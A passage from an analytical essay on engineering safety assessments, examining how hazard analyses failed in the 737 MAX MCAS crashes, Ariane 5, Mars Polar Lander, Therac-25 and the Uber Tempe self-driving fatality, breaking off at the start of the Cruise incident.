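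Because the hazard was rated major, MCAS was allowed to depend on one sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Each computer reads the sensor on its own side, and the computers alternate from flight to flight. KNKT found that Boeing could have given MCAS both readings but did not have to for a major hazard. Boeing also did not have to draw a fault tree or carry out a failure modes and effects analysis for MCAS, and it did neither. A fault tree would have shown the false sensor reading leading directly to the unwanted activation, with no AND gate in between. In a separate analysis of the air data system, Boeing examined the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other. It calculated that these two independent faults would practically never coincide, but a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

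KNKT argues that a higher rating would have led to a second sensor. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million flight hours, and KNKT estimates that sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million. But that estimate is based on a single failure in a fleet that had flown about 500,000 hours, with two sensors on each aeroplane. Boeing's longer record for the 737 suggests a lower rate. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 stall warnings during or soon after take-off, most of them due to angle-of-attack faults, or about one in 10 million hours. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any flight, so the relevant rate was about half that. At that rate, a single sensor could have met the hazardous limit as well. A hazardous rating would still have required a fault tree, in which someone might have noticed the weakness, but only a catastrophic rating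 would have prohibited the design outright.

### What the assessment left out

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility that MCAS would activate repeatedly. They judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would fully trim out each movement. But repeated activation is dangerous when pilots trim out too little, so their assumption excluded the case that needed study. If a pilot trims out only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree remains each time, and the fifth activation drives the stabiliser to its limit. The control column may become too heavy to hold long before then.

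The response Boeing expected from pilots also helped to keep the cycle going. Each use of the trim switches reset MCAS, so if a pilot pressed them briefly to relieve the force on the column, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later. According to KNKT, pilots could have countered this by trimming long enough to undo each movement completely, by using the cutout switches, or by no longer touching the trim switches, so that nothing reset MCAS. The last option is the opposite of what Boeing expected pilots to do and of what they learn.

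The other large omission was the alerts that a faulty sensor sets off in the cockpit. Boeing tested the hazard in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. On a real flight, the false reading would also trigger the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing simulated none of these alerts. The NTSB concluded that neither the tests nor the written assessment had examined how so many alerts at once would affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

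The two agencies disagree about which MCAS movements Boeing simulated. KNKT writes that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement, which would mean it kept the hazard rating for the 2.5-degree movement, about four times as large, without testing it. The NTSB writes that the tests went up to the maximum MCAS movement, and that after the March 2016 change pilots evaluated the hazard again in the simulator and left the rating unchanged. Even if the NTSB is right, the pilots tested the movement without other cockpit alerts, which probably made it look easier to handle than it was.

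The documents also made the problem hard to see. After the change to 2.5 degrees, Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment. It briefed the FAA's flight-test staff, but KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Reuters quotes the international panel's finding that MCAS was "not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the papers Boeing submitted. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

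Boeing's confidence in pilots also affected what it told them. Starting in March 2016, it proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences from the older 737, arguing that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures would cover any failure. The FAA agreed. The same assumption about pilots had now weakened the sensor design, the safety analysis and the training, much as the wrong severity rating did in the invented example of the fuel-pumping airliner.

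### Lion Air 610

On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aeroplane lifted off, and the speed and altitude messages followed. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer took several minutes to find it and start reading it. Meanwhile, the crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, but this crew never identified it as a runaway stabiliser. KNKT thinks the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The movement also differed from the failure pilots train for, in which the stabiliser runs continuously. Here it stopped by itself and responded to the trim switches, then started again after a pause.

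Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds was right about how quickly they would pull back on the column, but the safety of the aeroplane depended on how soon and how fully they would trim. The captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. On a 737, this normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, because MCAS could not have worked otherwise. The stabiliser therefore kept moving for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switches. At the second activation, the captain trimmed after eight seconds. KNKT considers the delay understandable, since pilots react to the force they feel on the column and have no direct sign of MCAS.

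Even so, the captain kept control for several minutes. After the crew briefly extended the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few activations. The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aeroplane needed. One activation moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units on the cockpit scale, and the first officer restored only 0.2. Further activations added to the imbalance until the pull on the column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), which was still not enough to stop the descent. The rules allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short time, and Boeing had assumed that countering the failure would not take exceptional strength.

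### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked. After the first crash, the FAA required the flight manual to include a description of the failure and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement and all of the next one, but the aeroplane was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

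This was the trained procedure, and it stopped MCAS. It also left the stabiliser in a nose-down position and turned off the electric trim that could have corrected it, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. Their remaining option was to turn the trim wheel by hand, but according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, manual trim was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aeroplane pitched down and did not recover.

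Boeing had counted the memorised procedure as a separate safeguard. On this flight, the procedure depended on the crew having already trimmed the aeroplane properly, so the wrong assumption about trimming also undermined the assumption about the procedure.

### The case against the crews and the mechanics

KNKT found serious faults in how people maintained and flew the Lion Air aeroplane. A US repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the sensor in 2017. The company had no written instructions for setting a switch on its test equipment, and the FAA had not noticed. An engineer in Bali fitted the sensor the day before the crash but did not record the results of the installation test, and the photographs he offered as proof were of a different aeroplane. Later trials showed that a proper test would have revealed the misalignment.

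A cockpit message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might also have led the mechanics to the fault. The certified design included this message, but a Boeing contractor's software left it out on aeroplanes without an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake after the MAX entered service, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for the next software update.

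The crew made mistakes too. The first officer's training records had noted difficulties with handling the aeroplane and identifying checklists. Neither pilot declared an emergency, so the air traffic controller kept giving them headings to fly, eight in all, while they struggled with the controls. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aeroplane safely to Jakarta with the same fault.

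Investigators disagree about the pilots' role in the crash of Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that it left out the crew's performance, and both named pilot error as a critical contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. They also blamed the sensor failure on a bird strike, rejecting the Ethiopian view that a production defect had probably caused it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports general agreement that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but adds that some people involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance played an even greater part.

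These criticisms are well founded as an account of what happened on the day, and airlines can learn from them, but they are much weaker as a defence of the hazard assessment. The assessment existed to deal with events like a bad sensor, whether caused by a careless repair or a bird. It also had to allow for imperfect crews, since the major rating was a prediction about how airline pilots would behave. Three crews faced this failure, and two lost their aeroplanes. The crew that survived had a third pilot in the cockpit and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, through 12 activations, to reach for the cutout switches. Three flights are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they contradict Boeing's assumption that crews were certain to respond correctly.

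Better-trained crews might have coped more often. But Boeing sold the MAX to airlines around the world, and KNKT recommended that the company design for a wider range of qualified pilots. KNKT also noted that the pilots who demonstrated compliance during certification were test pilots, who are usually more skilled than airline pilots and know more about the design. However, test pilots train to imitate an average crew, and airline pilots took part in some of the evaluations. The Ethiopian crash is a harder case for Boeing's critics because the crew had been warned about the failure. But the crew used the prescribed switches and still lost the aeroplane, which is evidence that the failure was more severe than "major".

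None of the main American reviews settles how to divide the blame. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency's 2019 recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions, so they can't be used to judge whether the crews were at fault. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report, and their inquiry covered Boeing and the FAA, not the airlines.

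### What the rules now ask about pilots

Boeing followed FAA guidance from 1988 that allowed a manufacturer to assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure. One condition was that the manufacturer had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found that nobody had a method for calculating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory".

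In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked that Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified airliners, consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and to write them into its rules. It also asked the FAA to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together.

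For the MAX, Boeing mostly reduced how much the aeroplane depended on the pilots. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement as the first three safety issues in its review. The revised software allows one MCAS activation for each high-angle event and limits the movement so that pilots can hold the nose up with the column alone. The JATR panel had urged this approach, in which designers deal with a hazard through the design before they rely on pilots to act. The new analysis still contained a mistake despite better scrutiny. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records an error in a fault tree for a runaway stabiliser at low altitude, and the board required Boeing to supply a root cause analysis of it. The board also accepted an integrated safety assessment that Boeing had completed in August 2020.

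For other airliners, Congress ordered the FAA by law in December 2020 to require a safety assessment of any significant change to an existing model. The assessment must cover the change's effects on the whole aeroplane and use realistic pilot response times. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which replaced the 1988 version, specialists must judge whether the crew can cope, and analysts should consider a late or missing response.

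If Boeing's analysts had considered such a response to the 2.5-degree version activating repeatedly, they would have had to consider a crash as a possible outcome. But a manufacturer may still count the pilots' response as successful once its specialists judge it reasonable.

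## How can a system fail while doing what its requirements say?

Nobody could have intervened in two space losses of the 1990s, so they raise no dispute like the one over the 737 MAX pilots. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, disappeared on 3 December 1999 during an automatic descent, while it was out of contact with Earth. Leveson argues that in both cases the components met their specified requirements, and that the trouble came from their effects on the whole system.

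### Ariane 5 and the function it did not need

Ariane 5 used an inertial reference system to determine its orientation and motion. The system had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, and it sent its results to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. It was practically the same as the system on the earlier Ariane 4, especially in its software. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the loss of the rocket to a part of that software that served no purpose after liftoff.

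This alignment function finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. It assumes the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless in flight. The engineers of the earlier Ariane rockets nevertheless kept it running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, until about 40 seconds after lift-off, in case the countdown was held in its last seconds. This gave the ground equipment time to take back control without a new alignment, which would have taken at least 45 minutes and might have made the rocket miss a short launch window. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

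Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and could not use the feature. The project kept it for "commonality reasons", presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

While it ran, the function calculated the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the horizontal bias became too large for 16 bits and the conversion caused an exception, an error that interrupts the program. The function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

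The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four because the project wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision, but the source code did not refer to any justification for it. Lions concludes that the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this.

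The rocket could have survived the failed conversion. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. This is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since a backup can take over. But the backup unit had the same hardware and software and was measuring the same flight, and it had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and it broke apart.

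Both units were in working order when they switched themselves off. The backup protected the rocket against independent breakdowns but not against a mistake shared by both units, the kind of failure that dominated the risk in the earlier calculation with three barriers. Separately written software might have helped, though perhaps not much. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, cites experiments showing that programs written by independent groups don't fail independently, because the same difficult inputs tend to cause errors in them. A second team on Ariane 5 might have protected the horizontal bias variable, but it would have had the same instruction to shut down after an exception, and it would also have lacked information about the flight path.

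The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Leveson calls this decision "very strange", and the inquiry gives no reason for it. The supplier tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than it would meet on Ariane 5, but never with an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. It could have done this on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation.

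Engineers could also have found the error when they simulated complete flights. They originally planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they thought the artificial signals would not be precise enough and partly because they thought the units should already count as fully qualified. Lions considers these arguments technically valid but thinks the project should have given up some precision to test the whole system together. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

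### Mars Polar Lander and the missing sentence

The cause of the Mars Polar Lander loss is less certain. To save money, the project did not have the lander send data during its descent, so no telemetry shows what happened. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, considered 33 possible failures and rated seven as plausible in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board had little doubt that the most probable cause was a premature shutdown of the descent engines. However, two small probes that travelled to Mars with the lander also fell silent, which an engine shutdown on the lander cannot explain. The board found four plausible causes for the loss of the probes, which had never had a full impact test with their power on.

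The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor falsely signal contact for a moment. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings, one lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, and a shorter one could not. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, at least one leg produced a long enough false signal each time.

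The software stored the false touchdown signal caused by the legs' movement. About a minute later, at an altitude of 40 metres, it was allowed to act on a touchdown signal. It first checked for sensors that were wrongly showing contact, but by then the legs had stopped moving and the sensors read correctly. The false signal was still stored, so the software would have shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The team working on the next lander corrected the fault with one line of code that cleared the stored signal.

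The system-level requirements did contain a protection against early readings. JPL compares them with the software requirements that engineers derived from them:

| System requirement | What the software requirements kept |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Read each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the readings until 12 metres (later 40) above the surface | Nothing |
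| Test each sensor before use and ignore any that has failed | When touchdown detection is enabled, mark a sensor as bad if two readings in a row show contact |
| Decide that the lander has touched down after two successive readings from one sensor | The same, from any good sensor |

The missing requirement was a single sentence meant to guard against failed sensors and possible brief false signals, but it mentioned neither danger. Starting the readings early was also a precaution. Sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on other missions, so the engineers wanted to keep the load constant. The early readings let the false signals into the software, and the requirement that should have made them harmless was not carried over from one document to the other.

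The program met the software requirements in the table. It had two successive readings of contact from a sensor that passed its check, and those requirements did not specify how recent the readings had to be. The program did not meet the system requirements, though a programmer might have disputed even that, because "use" could mean acting on the readings, and the software did not act on them until 40 metres.

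The tests missed the error partly because the testers checked the software against its stated requirements, and this protection was not among them. They did try a sensor that was stuck on permanently. The software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. Three other opportunities came closer:

- On 16 June 1997, a test of the legs produced the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering them. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.
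- On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors gave no response because a wiring drawing was wrong. Technicians corrected the wiring, pushed up the footpads by hand and saw that the sensors now registered contact. They did not unfold the legs again.
- Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. The description of the software and its testing from Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, left them with no concerns.

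A test on the next lander revealed the error. An engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the software later commanded the engines to shut down.

JPL recommends that projects make more use of fault trees. Leveson objects that engineers developed the method for parts that wear out, and that it is not very effective against design errors, the only kind that software has. The history of this lander partly supports both views. The fault tree listed the right failure, but the specialists relied on a description of what the software was supposed to do. Another fault tree, drawn up after the loss, led investigators to examine the code itself, where they found a separate error that could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver.

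The people involved also had little time to discuss their work with each other. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars landing, and many developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods. JPL blames these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups.

### Would it have helped to record the reasons?

A requirement on Ariane 5 stayed in place after the reason for it no longer applied, while nobody passed on the reason for a requirement on Mars Polar Lander, and the requirement was then lost. An obvious remedy is to record the rationale and assumptions beside each requirement. Lions recommends that engineers give justification documents as much attention as code and identify every assumption the code makes about the values it will receive. Leveson also wants specifications to include the reasons for design decisions and what the software must not do, though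 she notes that industry standards often forbid such negative requirements.

Recording the reason for the alignment requirement would probably have changed little on Ariane 5, because the project seems to have knowingly kept a function that the new rocket didn't need. A note about the unprotected variable, such as "horizontal bias fits in 16 bits on an Ariane 4 trajectory", would have been more useful, because it would have given anyone reusing the software a reason to check the Ariane 5 trajectory. But they would still have needed the trajectory data, which the partners had left out of the specification, and someone would have had to be responsible for the check.

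For the lander, a reason written beside the missing sentence could easily have been left out too. Checking that every system requirement had a counterpart in the software requirements would have been a more direct way to find the gap. If the reason had been recorded, an engineer might have connected it with the false signals that the leg test later produced. But it could also have given false reassurance. JPL suggests that a systems engineer who heard about the signals might have thought the 40-metre rule had already dealt with them.

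The case for recording reasons is stronger for Mars Climate Orbiter, which entered the Martian atmosphere too low and was lost ten weeks before the lander arrived. Leveson relates the developers' account of the mistake. They had reused software from an earlier spacecraft and replaced its thruster equation with one for a different thruster. The old equation included a factor of 4.45 to convert imperial units to metric, but no comment clearly explained it, and the developers left it out of the new one. A one-line comment might have prevented the mistake. Acceptance testing did not reveal it because the engineers made the same mistake when they calculated the expected answer by hand.

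However, engineers can only record assumptions they know they are making, and they can miss the one that matters in a long list, as happened with the documentation on Ariane 5. Leveson therefore calls for a new safety analysis whenever software is reused in a new setting. Her claim that all earlier experience is irrelevant to safety once the environment changes seems too strong, since the Ariane 4 flights were good evidence that the unit could guide a rocket, though they provided no evidence about higher horizontal speeds. Rewriting working software is also risky, and Leveson acknowledges that the Ariane team had good reason to be wary of changes. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months, partly because of errors they had made in changing its command software.

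### What a proof against the specification can show

Tests try a program on a selection of inputs. A formal proof uses mathematics to show that the program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. Its conclusion has the form:

*If the environment behaves as described in A, the program will behave as described in S.*

The system is safe only if A accurately describes the place where the program will run and S is enough to prevent harm. The proof of the program does not establish either condition.

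On Ariane 5, the problem with a formal proof would have been its assumptions. Suppose the engineers had tried to prove that horizontal bias always fits in 16 bits. If they had assumed an Ariane 4 trajectory, the proof could have succeeded and remained mathematically valid even though the rocket broke up. If they had assumed no limit on horizontal speed, the proof would have failed at the dangerous conversion. That would have been a useful warning, but they had already identified the conversion as a risk and argued that the value could not grow too large. They would probably have put the same argument into the proof as an assumption. A proof could also have confirmed that both inertial reference units would shut down after any exception, as the specification required.

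A proof that the Mars Polar Lander software met its requirements would have succeeded even though the program was faulty, because the weakness was in the specification, S. If S had also included the missing protection, in a precise form such as "no reading taken above 40 metres may affect the engine shutdown", the proof would have failed. An automatic checker could then have displayed the fatal sequence, in which a sensor shows contact at 1,500 metres and no contact at 40 metres, and the engines stop anyway. Testers can easily fail to try such a brief signal.

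Engineers can also use formal methods to check one specification against another. If the lander's engineers had written both the system and software requirements in mathematical form, they could have checked whether a program that met the software requirements would always meet the system requirements. They would have found the gap before anyone wrote the code. But the system requirements would still have had to come from people who understood how the legs and sensors behaved.

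Computer scientists have disagreed about how far better programming tools would have helped Ariane 5. According to *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an online guide to the debate, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that a different programming language would have avoided the problem. If the language had required explicit handling of every such error, a programmer would have had to write down what should happen when the conversion failed. Ken Garlington replied that they had not shown this to be more reliable than other precautions. Gérard Le Lann argued that the failure had little to do with software and was one of systems engineering, a view the guide calls "compelling".

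Le Lann's view fits the inquiry's evidence better, although the unprotected conversion was also a software design error. The Ariane 5 specification already required the processor to shut down after an exception. If engineers had used a language that made them state a response explicitly, they might have stated that same shutdown. Lions recommends that a sensor keep sending its best estimate instead. To choose between these responses, an engineer has to know that the backup will receive the same input and that the rocket cannot fly if both units shut down.

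## What happens when a hazard is missing from the analysis?

Boeing's analysts and the Ariane engineers had considered the dangers they misjudged. In three other accidents, one with a radiotherapy machine and two with self-driving cars, the analysis or the design did not account for the situation that hurt people.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the strong beam came on without the target and its filter in place, the patient received a huge dose. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. There was never an official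 investigation, so the public record of how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty components and random disturbances such as electrical noise. Yet the tree had a box for the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of 1 in 100 billion, and another for the wrong mode, with a probability of 4 in a billion. AECL did not justify either number in its report. If these were rates per hour and each of the 11 machines in service ran for 2,000 hours a year, hospitals could expect one wrong selection in about 11,000 years, even at the higher rate.

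The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on the computer for many of these checks and did not carry over all the hardware. Computing Cases' *System Safety*, a teaching case, attributes the analysts' confidence partly to the age of the code, much of which had run for years on the Therac-6 and Therac-20 without detectable errors.

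That record was misleading, because the Therac-20 had one of the faults that later killed patients. If an operator entered the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the screen showed the correction but part of the software kept the old setting. The Therac-20's independent hardware interlocks prevented an overdose when this happened, which reduced the fault to a nuisance and contributed to the good record that made the interlocks look unnecessary.

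When the first overdose reports arrived, AECL's analysis had therefore already excluded the real cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the problem and suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the machines and claimed that this improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. The machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was modified that September. Leveson and Turner report that in December a woman treated there developed striped reddening of the skin on her hip. AECL told the hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused it.

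In March 1986 the machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a fatal overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the overdose either and told the staff that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put it back into use, and a second patient received a fatal overdose in April. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found by experiment that fast typing triggered the fault.

The fault tree analysis is the most likely source of AECL's certainty, which went well beyond what a failed attempt to reproduce the problem could justify. It does not explain all of AECL's response, because a fault that depends on typing speed is hard to reproduce, and an engineer who did not trust the analysis might also have suspected the switch first.

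Correcting the first software fault did not make the machine safe. A different one caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. A counter that triggered the check on the turntable's position could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An independent interlock on the turntable could have stopped the beam in both cases.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, describes a second analysis that AECL carried out later. This time AECL included software in the fault trees, but gave every kind of software event the same "generic failure rate" of 1 in 10,000 per hour. Under the same assumptions about use, that rate means about two software failures a year. The sidebar compares using a single rate for software to using one for every type of car failure. AECL acknowledged that its results depended on the number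 it chose.

The code inspection was more useful. A consultant found no incorrect path in the functions controlling beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex, and the time too short, for much confidence in them. Without needing to know a failure rate, AECL decided to fit both functions with interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from errors in requirements, such as omissions. But AECL had made an earlier error by leaving coding errors out of its hazard analysis, so it had no reason to keep a barrier against them.

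### The Tempe test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), mentions no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 350 feet away.

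Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians also had no goal unless they were near a crossing. The software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. It also stopped using an object's past positions whenever the object's class changed.

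| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
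| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it also assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. For four seconds, neither prediction put her in the car's path. If the software had kept her past positions, it would probably have predicted the collision much earlier, however it classified her.

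The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

The software's rule for braking after the delay mattered more than the delay itself. The software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact, but it needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The rule would therefore have prevented hard braking even without the delay.

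Maximum braking could still have reduced the harm. If the brakes had acted at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been nearer 35 mph. The late prediction, the rule and the limit would all have had to change for braking in the last second to make much difference.

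The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

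Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crossings. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they often met such pedestrians. Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. The training therefore covered the hazard, but the software did not properly account for it. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so it is unclear whose job it would have been to compare the software with the training.

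### Should the operator come first?

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and last looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, along with poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a system that usually works. It also cited the pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the state's weak oversight of testing.

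Good reasons support this order. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and NTSB tests showed that hard braking in that time would have stopped the car. Uber employed an operator because the software was still under development and everyone involved expected it to make mistakes. The operator broke an explicit ban on using a phone.

The case against it also comes largely from the NTSB's own findings. The agency calls the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A risk assessment should therefore allow for such distraction. Uber also had evidence of the problem, because its infrequent checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. Yet investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings,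 although she had completed the route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its cars, partly so that it could run more of them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

The NTSB mostly ordered the failures by how close each was to the crash, but the wider dispute over root causes shows that this choice is open to challenge. Asking what would have prevented the crash does not settle the order, because an attentive operator probably would have, and so would better software. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

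Efforts to prevent another crash should start with the risk assessment, because a replacement operator would have had the same software, the same disabled brakes and no one in the next seat. The NTSB's recommendations support this priority, as all six went to Uber, government bodies or an association of state officials. But a reader who sees only the probable cause will learn that the driver was watching television and will not learn about the risk assessment.

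### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before hitting her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

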